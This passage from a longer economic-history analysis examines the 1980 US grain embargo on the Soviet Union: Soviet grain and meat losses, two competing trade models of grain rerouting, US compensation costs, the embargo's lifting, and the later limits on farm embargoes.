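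The 1980 harvest was also far below the average crop that the CIA had assumed in its March projections. Its analysts had warned that a crop of about 200 million tons would cut that year's meat output by another half a million tons. The actual crop was even smaller, but meat output was higher than they had predicted for a 200-million-ton crop. Since the CIA's model overstated the effect of a bad harvest, it may well have overstated the effect of the embargo too, so 2 percent is best read as an upper limit.

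The timing suggests that feed was short before the new harvest came in. Cochrane found that state and collective farms produced more meat in the first five months of 1980 than in the same months of 1979, but their output for the year to date was 3 percent below the 1979 level by the end of July and 4 percent below by the end of August. He suggested that farms were sending lighter animals to slaughter and that some managers were holding animals back in the hope of getting more feed. The Monitor's opinion piece reported that average slaughter weights fell by 5 percent for cattle and 8 percent for pigs between 1978 and 1980. The embargo and the poor 1979 crops both contributed to the lower weights, and no one has a reliable way to separate their effects.

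Soviet managers protected their herds, which were about the same size at the end of 1980 as at the start. They gave scarce feed first to poultry, which turn it into meat most efficiently. Using up grain reserves postponed part of the shortage until the following year. After the second bad harvest, the CIA thought that stocks were dangerously low by Soviet standards and that feed supplies in 1980–81 could fall by another 5 to 10 percent.

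The Soviet government offset the fall in domestic meat production by buying meat abroad. The CIA estimated these imports at 700,000 tons or more in 1980, a record. The opinion piece, though it argued that the embargo hurt, said that meat imports had more than tripled. That implies an increase of at least 470,000 tons, about as much as domestic output had fallen, so total meat supplies hardly changed. However, the Soviet Union had to pay for the imports in hard currency, and the CIA had expected it to pay substantially higher prices for anything above its usual amount because the world market was tight.

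### How much grain the Soviet Union lost

The CIA estimated that the embargo kept 8.4 million tons of grain out of the Soviet Union, one of the highest estimates. The Economic Research Service put the loss at no more than 3 million tons in its 1986 study of embargoes for Congress. The figures differ mostly because the two agencies were measuring different things.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The CIA's larger figure covers the agreement year. For the marketing year, which ended in June 1980, the CIA and Cochrane both estimated the loss at 6 million tons. That marketing year leaves out the summer of 1980, and the embargo did not affect its first half, when the Soviet Union imported 16.9 million tons.

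The baseline is more open to argument, because nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have imported without an embargo. The CIA's baseline of 36 million tons was about 70 percent more than Soviet imports in any of the three previous agreement years, and it would have required the ports to work near their limit for twelve months. They could probably have come close, since they received 16.9 million tons between July and December 1979, a rate of about 34 million a year. With 34 million as the baseline, the loss falls to a little over 6 million tons, so doubt about the baseline can explain only 2 million of the 5 million tons in dispute.

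Meat accounts for most of the rest. Alex McCalla, who led the 1986 study, told Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* that the embargo had "limited effect on Russia getting what they want," in part because the Soviets bought meat as well as grain from others. On the CIA's figures, Soviet farms used about 13 tons of grain to produce each ton of pork, so importing an extra 470,000 tons of meat saved roughly 6 million tons of grain. Subtracting that from 8.4 million tons leaves about 2.4 million, which is within the department's limit. The match is rough because the Soviet Union might have bought some of that meat without an embargo.

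Critics of the embargo said in 1981 that the Soviets had replaced 15 of the 17 million embargoed tons, partly by cutting their own exports to Eastern Europe. That estimate seems too high. The CIA counted 8.6 million tons of replacement, and even if the whole rise in Eastern Europe's imports had gone to cover missing Soviet deliveries, the total would still have been under 12 million. The critics may have counted all sales by other countries as replacements. Those countries sold the Soviet Union 15.7 million tons in the marketing year, but they had been expected to sell 10 million even without the embargo.

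The Monitor's opinion piece was wrong in the opposite direction. It argued that the poor harvest would have led Soviet buyers to seek another 15 to 20 million tons, and that the embargo had also denied them part of this, but Soviet ports could not have unloaded the extra grain.

A loss of 6 to 8 million tons is the better figure for judging how well the embargo kept grain out, but the smaller estimate is closer to its effect on the Soviet diet. Zeimetz (1987), in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, found little short-term effect on Soviet feed and livestock, because the country had grain in reserve and could buy grain, oilseeds and animal products elsewhere. She thought Moscow later reconsidered its growing dependence on imported grain, not only because of the embargo but also because Soviet harvests had fallen, hard currency was short, and the oil and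 gas that paid for the grain bought less of it than before.

The loss was also temporary. By 25 January 1981 the Soviet Union had arranged to buy 29 million tons for the agreement year ending that September, and the CIA expected it to import 34 million with the embargo still in force. That was as much as its ports could handle with the smaller ships it had to use under the embargo. Within a year, the number of berths in Odessa and Leningrad had replaced foreign governments' willingness to sell as the limit on Soviet grain imports. Lifting the embargo would allow larger ships and might add about 100,000 tons to the year's meat output, less than 1 percent.

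## Why a partial embargo reroutes grain: two models and their numbers

Other exporters found grain for the Soviet Union in 1980 largely by selling less to their usual customers. Those customers then needed a new supplier, and the United States had millions of tons it could no longer ship to the Soviet Union. Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues (1983), in *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the U.S. International Trade Commission, found that the additional American wheat sales went mainly to China, Brazil and Yugoslavia, and the additional coarse grain sales to Mexico and Japan. The easier it is for exporters to swap customers, the less a partial embargo hurts either side. Economists disagree about how easy it was in 1980, and estimates of the American loss from two models built on the same data are $98 million and $1.25 billion.

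### A swap with invented numbers

Suppose only the United States, Canada and Argentina sell wheat, and only the Soviet Union, Japan and Brazil buy it. All wheat is alike, and a ton costs $150 at an American port. Shipping a ton from the United States costs $20 to the Soviet Union and $15 to Brazil. Shipping from Argentina costs $25 to the Soviet Union and $15 to Brazil, and shipping from Canada to the Soviet Union costs $18. These freight rates are rounded from those in *Does Arbitraging Matter?* (Anania and McCalla, 1989), a study of the embargo. The United States then bans all wheat sales to the Soviet Union. The table shows sales in millions of tons before and after the ban.

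| Seller | To the Soviet Union | To Japan | To Brazil | Total sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 → 0 | 30 → 30 | 10 → 20 | 50 → 50 |
| Canada | 15 → 15 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 15 |
| Argentina | 0 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 5 | 15 → 15 |
| Total bought | 25 → 25 | 30 → 30 | 25 → 25 | 80 → 80 |

Argentina sends the Soviet Union 10 million tons of wheat that used to go to Brazil, and the United States sells Brazil 10 million tons that used to go to the Soviet Union. Every country buys or sells as much as before, so the only waste is in shipping. Argentine wheat costs $10 a ton more to ship to the Soviet Union than to Brazil, while American wheat costs $5 a ton less to ship to Brazil than to the Soviet Union. The swap therefore costs $5 a ton, or $50 million on a trade worth $12 billion.

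To draw wheat away from Brazil, the Soviet Union has to offer $175 a ton on arrival, up from $170, and it pays the higher price on all 25 million tons. Of the extra $125 million, $50 million covers the freight and $75 million goes to Canada, which ships no more wheat than before. The American price stays at $150.

### What gets in the way

The swap works only if the other sellers have enough grain. In the example, Canada and Argentina export 30 million tons and the Soviet Union needs 25 million. If it needed 40 million, it would go without at least 10 million. In 1980 the other exporters sold a net 45 million tons or so of wheat, and the Soviet Union bought 14 million. They sold a net 15 million tons of coarse grains, and the Soviet Union bought 11 million, a figure the embargo had already reduced. Wheat was therefore easy to replace, and corn was much harder. About 13 million of the 17 million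 tons that Carter withheld were corn.

Existing contracts slow the rerouting of grain. If a Brazilian mill has already bought next season's Argentine wheat, Argentina must break the contract or wait for it to expire before selling that wheat to the Soviet Union. Contracts can also prolong the new trade pattern, as Argentina's five-year agreement with the Soviet Union did after the embargo ended.

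Grain also varies in quality, and a miller who blends a particular kind of wheat may not want a cheaper one from somewhere else, so an exporter with unsold grain has to offer a discount to win a new customer. The buyer's ports must be able to handle the ships arriving by the new routes, and the Soviet Union struggled with this in 1980.

### Two models of the same embargo

Abbott, Paarlberg and Patterson (1988), in *Supplier Substitutability by Importers*, compared two models of the wheat and coarse grain markets in 1980, the only full calendar year of the embargo. In both models, harvests and opening stocks were fixed, and a given country's total imports or exports responded to price in the same way. The models differed only in how importers chose among sellers.

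The first was a spatial equilibrium model, which works like the invented example. Wheat from any country is a perfect substitute for wheat from any other, and buyers take whatever is cheapest on arrival. Leaving out taxes and subsidies, its key condition is:

**price in the buying country ≤ price in the selling country + cost of transport**

The two sides are equal on every route that carries grain. If the right-hand side is larger, grain from that seller is too expensive and none moves. When an embargo closes one route, the model's solution becomes the next cheapest way to serve everyone. Freight rates on different routes are similar, so prices barely change.

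The second was an Armington model, named after the economist Paul Armington, who proposed in 1969 that buyers treat the same good from different countries as different products. An importer first decides how much wheat to buy in total, then divides the order among sellers by this rule:

**purchases from a seller = total imports × b × (average import price ÷ that seller's price)^σ**

The constant b is based on past trade and is roughly the seller's usual share of the market. The exponent σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a buyer switches between sellers when their prices diverge. If σ is 3, a 1 percent rise in the price of Canadian wheat relative to Australian wheat lowers the ratio of Canadian to Australian wheat the buyer purchases by about 3 percent. If σ is zero, the buyer keeps the same proportions at any price. As σ grows toward infinity, the Armington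 model approaches the spatial model.

Patterson had estimated these elasticities from annual trade data. For wheat they ranged from zero in Japan and China to 4.7 in Western European countries outside the European Community. The Soviet figures were 3.67 for wheat but only 0.15 for coarse grains, so in the model the Soviet Union hardly reacted to price differences between corn suppliers.

The 1980 trade figures already included the embargo's effects, so Abbott and colleagues calculated what trade would have been without the limit on American sales or the Soviet agreement with Argentina, and took the difference as the effect of the embargo. The Armington model also required an assumption about how Moscow would have divided its purchases, so they used its buying pattern in 1978 and 1979.

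| Effect of the embargo, 1980 | Spatial model | Armington model |
|---|---|---|
| US wheat price | −0.54% | −4.77% |
| US coarse grain price | −0.15% | −2.81% |
| US grain exports, million tons | −0.3 | −4.6 |
| US export earnings from grain | −$98 million | −$1,251 million |
| Argentine wheat price | +4.1% | +24.1% |
| Argentine coarse grain price | +1.5% | +82.4% |
| Argentine sales to the Soviet Union, million tons | +5.5 | +2.2 |
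| Total Soviet grain imports, million tons | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The United States loses a similar amount of sales to the Soviet Union in both models, 8.5 million tons in the spatial model and 9.1 million in the Armington model. In the spatial model, the United States finds other buyers for almost all of that grain. For example, Canada diverts wheat from Eastern Europe to the Soviet Union, and American wheat replaces it in Eastern Europe. Only a few trade routes change, but they change a great deal.

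In the Armington model, the United States replaces only half of the lost sales, through many small gains in other markets. The largest gain is 823,000 tons of coarse grain to Japan. Customers outside the Soviet Union prefer their existing mix of suppliers and buy more American grain only at a discount. That discount applies to all American grain exports, so a little under half of the $1.25 billion loss comes from lower prices on grain the United States still sold.

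Argentina gains in both models. In the spatial model, it sells the Soviet Union a lot of grain at slightly higher prices because its old customers switch readily to American grain. In the Armington model, those customers are reluctant to give up Argentine grain, so the price has to rise steeply before much of it becomes available. Brazil's wheat import price falls by 0.4 percent in the spatial model and rises by 4.4 percent in the Armington model.

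### Why the choice of model settles so much

Abbott and colleagues tested whether other assumptions could explain the gap between the two models. In the spatial model, they varied how strongly Soviet and Canadian trade responded to price over a wide range, and the fall in the US wheat price changed by only 8 cents a ton. In the Armington model, they replaced Patterson's elasticities with a set that was generally higher. This reduced the fall in the wheat price from 4.77 to 2.88 percent, still more than five times the fall in the spatial model. They concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the numbers they put into it.

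This is true, but σ is itself one of those numbers, and a spatial model amounts to an Armington model with σ set to infinity. Assuming that all grain is identical therefore already implies that an embargo on one buyer will do little. The Economic Research Service concluded in 1986 that the 1980 embargo barely changed the level of US or world trade, though it changed who sold to whom. According to Anania and McCalla, part of that study used a spatial model. Abbott and colleagues and Anania and McCalla also took their estimates of how countries respond to price from the Economic Research Service study, so the three studies are not independent.

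The Armington model has the opposite bias. If a country bought nothing from a seller in the past, b is zero and the model predicts that the country will never buy from that seller, however cheap the grain becomes. A small b has nearly the same effect. The elasticities also come from years of ordinary trade, when price differences were modest, so they are a poor guide to what a government does when its main supplier refuses to sell.

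In both models, the embargo reduces Soviet imports only by raising the price. In the Armington model, the Soviet price of coarse grains rises by 3.7 percent, which cuts imports by 0.56 million tons under the assumed Soviet response to price. Neither model includes port limits, late harvests or the other exporters' pledges. Both also start from actual Soviet imports in 1980, about 25 million tons, and so treat most of the reduction as one Moscow would have chosen anyway. This is why their Soviet losses are so far below the CIA's estimates of 6 to 8 million tons. The models are more useful for showing the effects on prices and American exports.

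### Which came closer to events

In December 1979 American and Argentine corn cost about the same. After Carter's announcement the Argentine price quickly rose to 25 percent above the American price. The premium shrank during 1980, and by early 1981 American corn was again the more expensive of the two. The 1.5 percent rise in the spatial model was far below the actual premium, and the Armington model's estimate was far too high. The 25 percent premium that a Soviet journalist reported for Argentine grain probably applies to the early purchases, not the whole year.

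Argentine wheat also became more expensive than Canadian wheat for a time, though it normally sold for less. That premium disappeared in the third quarter of 1980, when Canada began shipping more to the Soviet Union.

Each model also got some of the routes wrong. In the spatial model, only Canada and Argentina increased their wheat sales to the Soviet Union. In reality, all the wheat exporters other than the United States did, as in the Armington model. But the Armington model gave too large a share to the European Community and too small a share to Argentina.

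Abbott and colleagues preferred the Armington model for small disturbances and short periods, but thought large disturbances also required the spatial model. The Argentine corn premium supports this view, since it was large at first and had vanished a year later. Argentine sales also support it, since the extra tonnage in the first agreement year was close to the Armington figure and the CIA expected much larger sales in the second.

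*The Economics of Export Embargoes* (1987), which models the 1980 suspension, found that how quickly trade adjusts also depends heavily on how long people expect an embargo to last. An Argentine farmer who expects it to end after the next American election has less reason to plant more corn. Neither of the two models allows for planting.

American prices are harder to check because the government was buying grain to support them. Staff at the International Trade Commission ran 14 regressions on monthly prices and exports, and the embargo had no statistically significant effect in any of them. Commissioner Paula Stern thought that government purchases and new customers might have cancelled out the damage. Three other commissioners replied that the regressions left 46 percent of the variation unexplained on average, which was too much to conclude that the embargo had no effect. They were right,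 because an effect the size of the Armington model's, about 24 cents a bushel on wheat, could easily go undetected among the other causes of price changes that year.

Webb and Blakley (1980), in *The Effect of the Suspension of Wheat Sales to the USSR*, forecast that a maximally effective suspension would lower the price American farmers received for wheat by 26 cents a bushel and cut exports by 1.5 million tons, which is close to the Armington result. The Armington model thus implies that the actual, partial embargo hurt American wheat farmers about as much as Webb and Blakley expected a fully effective one to. This is another reason to treat the model's estimate as an upper one.

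### How much cooperation an embargo needs

Anania and McCalla used a spatial model of the wheat trade to simulate a complete ban on American sales to the Soviet Union, which was stricter than the real embargo. They varied how much other countries cooperated. A cooperating exporter kept its Soviet sales at their previous level, and a cooperating importer did not resell wheat. Without the ban, the Soviet Union would have imported 14.4 million tons, including 5.3 million from the United States.

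| Who cooperated | Soviet wheat imports, million tons | US wheat exports, million tons | US wheat price, dollars a ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.58 |
| All exporters, but importers resold grain | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.32 |
| All exporters except Argentina, but importers resold grain | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.50 |
| Everyone except Argentina | −0.4 | −0.3 | −1.60 |
| Everyone | −5.3 | −2.8 | −13.69 |

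The simulated embargo had little effect unless all exporters and importers took part. When the exporters cooperated but importers could resell, Eastern European countries bought more American wheat than they needed and resold 3.1 million tons to the Soviet Union. Other Western European countries did the same with 1.8 million tons of Canadian wheat. When importers also cooperated but Argentina did not, Argentina sent almost all of its 4.9 million tons of exports to the Soviet Union. Canada and Oceania replaced Argentina as suppliers to its customers in Africa and Asia, and the United States sold more to China and East Asia, which had bought from Oceania. In both cases the Soviet Union paid about $10 a ton more, an increase of roughly 6 percent.

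Argentina could defeat the ban alone because its wheat exports were nearly as large as the American sales it had to replace. It could not have done the same for corn, because its net exports of all coarse grains in 1980 were 3.7 million tons, and Carter withheld 13 million tons of American corn. Anania and McCalla concluded that embargoes are very likely to fail, but this conclusion is better supported for wheat than for corn, which mattered most in 1980.

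Their equations also show why full cooperation would have been hard to maintain. With only 9.1 million tons of wheat, the Soviet Union would have been willing to pay about $330 for one more ton, while Eastern European buyers would have been paying about $168. An exporter that broke its promise could have nearly doubled its price by selling to the Soviet Union, and it would have gained more if the other exporters kept their promises.

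Cooperation would also have cost the other exporters money, even if nobody cheated, because the United States would have sold its surplus wheat in their markets. In the simulation with full participation, Canada's exports fall by 0.6 million tons and its price by $13.49 a ton. Anania and McCalla proposed that the country imposing an embargo should either compensate its partners or cut its total exports by the amount it withholds. In January 1980 Washington promised only to respect the other exporters' traditional markets, which was less than either measure.

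## What the embargo cost the United States, and how it ended

Carter had promised to protect farmers from the embargo, but his officials had less than a day between the decision and the announcement to work out how. On 5 January 1980 Bob Bergland estimated that, without federal help, farm income and the value of agricultural exports would each fall by about $3 billion that year. The Agriculture Department expected prices to recover if it took as much grain off the market as the embargo had left unsold. It bought the exporters' Soviet contracts, bought grain, paid farmers to store grain and raised the loan rates.

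### Buying the Soviet contracts

On Sunday 6 January the grain companies told officials that they had already bought or hedged most of the grain for their Soviet orders. Without help, they said, they would have to dump it on the market or cancel their purchases from farmers and grain elevators, and some companies would go bankrupt. They brought no documents to support these claims. The department's general counsel ruled the same day that the Commodity Credit Corporation could buy the contracts, as long as farmers were the main beneficiaries. Mondale announced the offer the next day.

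The Corporation paid each company its contract price minus its usual profit. It also planned to deduct what a company could gain by filling old orders with cheaper grain bought after the embargo. It took on 202 contracts from 13 companies and resold almost all of them at weekly auctions between March and August. The original sellers bought back about three-quarters of the tonnage. The table uses figures from GAO's 1981 report on the compensation. The cost includes $163 million that the Corporation paid the companies to delay delivery.

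| Goods | Million tons | Cost, $ million | Loss on resale, $ million | Loss per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 8.9 | 1,344 | 256 | $29 |
| Wheat | 4.3 | 870 | 144 | $33 |
| Soybeans, meal and oil | 1.1 | 338 | 76 | $66 |
| Total | 14.4 | 2,552 | 475 | $33 |

GAO accepted that officials had to act quickly, because dumping the grain on the market would have pushed prices down further. But it objected that they had relied on the companies' word when committing $2.4 billion. It also saw no need for the soybean purchases, since the suspended contracts covered only about 1 percent of the 1979 soybean crop.

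Its most serious criticism concerned the companies' possible gains. A company that had sold more grain than it owned on 4 January could now buy the rest cheaply. The exporters proposed that a company should owe nothing for such gains if its purchases had covered its sales on even one day since its last Soviet contract. The Corporation's board agreed, over the objections of the department's inspector general. By June 1981 auditors had reviewed contracts worth $1.7 billion and identified deductions of only $5.3 million, almost all for normal profits. Nobody established whether the companies gained overall, because many had bought grain at high prices before the embargo and had to sell it for less.

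### Taking grain off the market

For corn, the department first relied on the farmer-owned reserve, which Congress had created in 1977. A farmer who put grain in the reserve received a loan and a storage payment but could not sell the grain without penalty until the national average price reached a set "release" level. In January 1980 the department raised the release level, increased the storage payments and waived the first year's interest on corn loans. It hoped farmers would store about 9 million tons, the amount of corn in the suspended contracts.

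By the end of March 1980, farmers had stored 4.3 million tons of grain in the reserve. Officials blamed the rules, which admitted only farmers who had left some land unplanted in 1979. Only a fifth of corn growers had done so. But the Agriculture Department's own January survey had found that eligible farmers held 17.4 million tons and intended to store only 4.6 million. When Congress opened the reserve to the other farmers in April, they added just 1.2 million tons.

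The department had put off buying corn directly because government stocks would compete with the grain farmers were storing. It began buying in earnest in March, and by the end of June it had bought 4.1 million tons of corn and 4.2 million tons of wheat for $978 million, through 43,929 contracts.

Grain prices had meanwhile fallen, recovered and, for wheat, fallen again. Corn in Chicago dropped from $2.62 to $2.30 a bushel in a week. By early February, wheat was above its pre-embargo level and corn was only slightly below. Wheat in Kansas City then fell from $4.29 in mid-February to $3.74 at the end of March.

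Rising interest rates and forecasts of a record corn crop contributed to weak prices in the spring. The department probably contributed too, because while it was buying wheat from farmers to raise the price, it still held contracts for another 4 million tons that traders knew it would eventually sell. Officials argued until late April about what price to wait for before selling. Mondale had warned at the 2 January meeting that traders would count government stocks as part of the supply, and for several months they did. Prices began to recover in May, largely because of a drought.

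GAO also found waste in the purchases. The Corporation paid about $57 million more than its own estimates of local market prices, a premium of 6 percent. Some of this was reasonable because prices were rising during the bidding, but officials estimated that more than half was an incentive to sell. In its largest wheat purchase, the Corporation paid more for damaged or poorly cleaned wheat than the local market paid for the best grade. The only type of wheat the embargo had stopped was hard red winter, the main type grown in Kansas. Farmers offered the Corporation more than enough of it to meet the target, but a third of the wheat it bought was other types.

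The auditors suggested that the department could have temporarily raised loan rates to pre-embargo prices, which might have made the contract purchases unnecessary. The department replied that it would have ended up owning the grain anyway and would have found it extremely difficult to lower the rates afterwards. It also thought GAO's main recommendation, a standing plan for future embargoes, was close to impractical. Reagan's officials were running the department by then, and they pointed out that their administration had revoked the embargo, not imposed it.

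### The bill, and whether farmers lost

The Economic Research Service later estimated the gross cost to the government at about $2.2 billion. The largest items that GAO could count total about $1.6 billion: a $475 million loss on the contracts, $978 million spent on grain and $141 million spent storing and moving that grain until September 1981. If the two agencies counted the same things, the remaining $600 million or so went to the reserve, the higher loan rates and smaller programmes. Lipovsky and colleagues found no separate estimates for these.

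The net cost was lower because the government still owned the grain it had bought. Most of the wheat went into a new reserve for famine relief, although GAO doubted that the poorer grades would be suitable for that use. Even so, the contract losses, storage and other programmes alone came to about $1.2 billion, close to the higher of the two model estimates of lost American export earnings in 1980.

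In its 1986 study for Congress, the Economic Research Service used trade models to estimate how exports and prices would have moved without the embargo, and compared the result with what farmers received from the government. It concluded that this aid had more than made up for the embargo's short-term effect on the income of farmers as a group.

This finding is plausible, but it has limits. GAO had concluded that it could not separate the embargo's effect on prices from the effects of the weather, interest rates and the compensation itself. Average compensation also did little for a farmer who sold corn in the second week of January to pay off a loan. The drought complicates the comparison too. According to a January 1981 Congressional Research Service report quoted by GAO, without the embargo the country would probably have faced a much tighter grain supply after the drought, with sharply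 higher feed costs. If so, grain farmers received lower prices late in 1980 than they would have without the embargo, while livestock farmers and shoppers benefited.

### The lost Soviet market

Farm and trade groups were more concerned about the embargo's effects in later years than in 1980. Lipovsky and colleagues surveyed companies that handled nearly 60 percent of American grain and soybean exports, along with trade associations and farm organisations. They reported that the embargo had damaged the country's reputation as a reliable supplier and had encouraged competitors to grow and export more.

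The trade figures seem to support them. The United States supplied about 71 percent of Soviet grain imports in the three marketing years from July 1976 to June 1979. The table shows the period that followed. I calculated the American tonnage from the shares.

| Marketing year | Soviet grain imports, million tons | US sales, million tons | US share | Argentina | Canada | European Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
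| 1978/79 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 74% | 9% | 14% | 1% |
| 1979/80 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 50% | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| 1980/81 | 34.0 | 8.2 | 24% | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| 1981/82 | 45.0 | 15.3 | 34% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| 1982/83 | 32.0 | 6.2 | 19% | 30% | 28% | 12% |

In 1981/82, the first full year after the embargo, American companies sold the Soviet Union more grain than in any marketing year before 1979. Their share of Soviet imports was lower because those imports had tripled since 1978/79 and other countries had supplied most of the increase. The share then fell to its lowest point in 1982/83, when no embargo was in force. The loss was greater for soybeans and soybean products, where the American share of Soviet purchases fell from 64 percent in 1978/79 to 4 percent in 1982/83 as the Soviet Union bought meal from Brazil and Western Europe instead.

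Long-term contracts made some of these changes last. Besides its agreement with Argentina, the Soviet Union promised to buy at least 25 million tons of Canadian grain over five years, with a billion Canadian dollars in guaranteed credit. Brazil agreed to supply soybeans, meal and corn. Zeimetz judged that the embargo caused the immediate fall in the American share, and that uncertainty over whether Washington would renew its own agreement may have kept the share low for the next two years. For later years, she gave more weight to Soviet sensitivity to price and stronger competition among exporters.

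The case that the embargo made competitors grow more grain is weaker. Canada's wheat harvest rose by 60 percent between 1979/80 and 1982/83, but the 1979 crop was poor, and the rise from 1977/78 was only 39 percent. Argentina's wheat harvest grew by nearly 80 percent after 1979/80, but it had already grown by more than 40 percent in the two years before.

Total American farm exports also kept rising during the embargo, to a record $44 billion in 1981, and fell only after it ended. The Congressional Research Service (1984) attributed the later decline largely to slow world economic growth and the debts of importing countries. The 1986 study gave the same causes and added the strong dollar, which rose by 26 percent against other major currencies between 1979 and 1982. Farmers were right that they had lost much of the Soviet market, but the embargo accounts for only a small part of their wider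 troubles in the 1980s.

### Did the compensation help competitors?

The 1986 study also found that the United States had lost markets because its price supports held up world prices. In *Domestic Policy Response Caused Long Term Damage* (1987), Bookins argued that this finding undermined the study's conclusion about the embargo, because the embargo had helped raise the supports.

After the embargo the government raised the loan rate for wheat from $2.35 a bushel, its level under the 1977 farm law, to $3.20. Congress started from this higher figure in its 1981 farm law and set a minimum of $3.55 for the 1982 crop. It had also raised the target price, which determined direct payments to farmers, from $3.40 to $3.63. Because the loan rate put a floor under American prices, a Canadian or French exporter could find buyers by charging slightly less. The stronger dollar made this floor worth even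 more to foreign growers in their own currencies.

The study responded that Congress would have raised the rates anyway to keep up with inflation. Bookins doubted that legislators would have raised a rate of $2.35 by more than 50 percent in a single step. But consumer prices rose by nearly 60 percent between 1977 and 1982, so a rate of $3.55 did not keep pace with them. The embargo probably brought the increase forward by a year or two and made it easier to pass, but it was probably not the main reason for the high rates of the mid-1980s. Bookins's account does support the department's 1981 statement to GAO that a loan rate raised in an emergency is hard to lower afterwards.

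### From the Iowa caucuses to the lifting

The embargo did Carter little harm at first. Senator Edward Kennedy, his rival for the Democratic nomination, attacked it in Iowa, but Carter won the caucuses there on 21 January 1980 by almost two to one. Many voters rallied behind the president after the invasion, and grain prices were recovering.

Farmers' support for the embargo weakened in the spring as wheat prices fell and Argentina's sales to Moscow grew. Cochrane recorded that Bergland had announced on 29 February that the government would not pay farmers to leave land idle that year, so they were planting for a market that had lost one of its largest customers. The June decision to let American companies sell foreign grain to the Soviet Union gave farmers another reason to object.

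Reagan promised during the campaign to end the embargo, which he said had unfairly singled out farmers to bear the cost of an ineffective policy. In November he won every Midwestern state except Minnesota, Mondale's home state. The embargo did not decide the election, since Carter had also lost Iowa in 1976, and inflation and the hostage crisis in Iran hurt him everywhere. But farm-state Republicans could now hold Reagan to his promise.

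Reagan did not immediately keep his promise to lift the embargo. John Block, his agriculture secretary and an Illinois farmer, wanted it lifted, although he had said around the time of his confirmation hearings that food could serve geopolitical purposes. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, argued for delay. Soviet forces were threatening Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government, and Haig thought Soviet leaders would take a one-sided concession as a sign of weakness. Block's side could point out that the Soviet Union was already importing about as much grain as its ports could handle, so keeping the embargo would achieve little.

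Block's side was right about the grain, but Carter had presented the embargo as a test of resolve, so ending it would also send a message about American resolve. Reagan waited three months, then lifted the embargo on 24 April 1981 without asking for anything in return. He said that lifting it in his first weeks might have misled Moscow, but that nobody could now mistake the American position on Afghanistan. The Heritage Foundation had described the embargo as lasting until American policymakers rescinded it or Soviet troops left Afghanistan, which they did not do until February 1989.

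After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan announced sanctions against the Soviet Union. He postponed talks on a new grain agreement but did not restrict grain sales. *Impact of Trade Embargo with USSR on U.S. Economy*, an American government paper, estimated that a new embargo on all trade would add at least $6 billion to $8 billion to spending on farm programmes, about three times the gross cost in 1980. Farm prices had weakened and price supports were higher, so the government would have had to absorb more of the loss.

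### The 1983 agreement and the new limits on embargoes

The two governments twice extended the 1975 agreement by a year and announced its replacement on 28 July 1983. The new agreement raised the Soviet minimum from 6 to 9 million tons a year and the amount Moscow could buy without consulting from 8 to 12 million. Each ton of soybeans or soybean meal, up to 500,000 tons, counted as two tons of grain. Soviet negotiators insisted on dropping the clause that had let the United States reduce sales when its own supply was short. American negotiators apparently used their strong position in corn to get a larger commitment on wheat, according to GAO's 1989 study of the agreements.

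Congress meanwhile made farm embargoes more expensive and harder to impose. The 1981 farm law required the government to compensate farmers if a president restricted farm exports to a country for foreign policy or national security reasons without stopping all American exports to that country. The requirement covered any product of which the country had bought more than 3 percent of American exports in the previous year. The government would have to pay farmers the difference between the market price and "parity", raise the loan rate to parity, or combine the two. Parity was the price that would give a bushel the same buying power it had in a base period early in the century, and it was then far above the market price. The previous farm law had offered similar protection, but only for embargoes meant to relieve shortages at home.

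An amendment that took effect on 11 January 1983 barred presidents from stopping farm exports contracted before an embargo was announced, if delivery was due within 270 days. Exporters and farm groups welcomed it almost unanimously, though some wanted protection without a time limit because they thought even the threat of an embargo hurt sales.

This rule would have removed most of the force of Carter's embargo. By January 1980 the Soviet Union had contracted for about 22 million of its 25 million tons, and the contracts the government took over were for delivery by August, within the 270 days. Carter could have blocked only the last 3 million tons or so. But the rule did not apply during a national emergency declared by the president, and Carter had declared one over the Iranian hostages in November 1979. Read literally, the law might still have let him impose the full embargo.

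The 1985 farm law went further in principle. It declared that American policy was to restrict farm exports only in a national emergency and under the most compelling circumstances, and not to break existing contracts (Roehrich, 1986, *Food Security Act of 1985*). This statement of policy committed future presidents less firmly than the compensation and contract rules did.

None of these laws could make the Soviet Union buy American grain. The 1983 agreement required it to buy at least 4 million tons of wheat a year, but in the third year it bought less than 200,000 tons because other exporters were cheaper. The United States had started a new export subsidy in 1985 but at first excluded the Soviet Union for foreign policy reasons. In August 1986 the Reagan administration offered Moscow a subsidy that was too small to attract any purchases, so it offered a larger one in April 1987. Over two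 years, Soviet buyers took almost 13 million tons of subsidised wheat. The subsidies cost the Treasury about $450 million, or some 94 cents a bushel, compared with an average of about 37 cents on Soviet wheat in 1972.

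## Did the embargo fail? Judgments by what it was for

Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan when Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, and most writers since have considered it a failure. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* lists it among the famous cases behind pessimists' view that sanctions do not work, along with Iraq in the 1990s, Castro's Cuba and Mussolini's Italy. By August 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why grain embargoes never work* had already judged that the Soviet Union was "merely inconvenienced" while American farmers, grain companies and taxpayers paid.

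That verdict is right about coercion, because the embargo did not change Soviet conduct in Afghanistan. But it is too harsh about punishment, because the Soviet Union did lose money and some meat. The real disagreement is about signalling, which mattered most to Carter and left the least evidence.

### Coercion

Critics can fairly judge the embargo by whether Soviet troops left Afghanistan, because the administration publicly linked it to their withdrawal. Carter's defenders say the embargo never had that aim, since he told his advisers on 2 January 1980 that nothing the United States did would get the troops out. But Paige Bryan of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who wrote the Heritage Foundation's review of the embargo, reported that administration spokesmen had confirmed withdrawal as one of its purposes. In October 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor, the administration was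 also insisting that it could not draw up new grain contracts while Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan.

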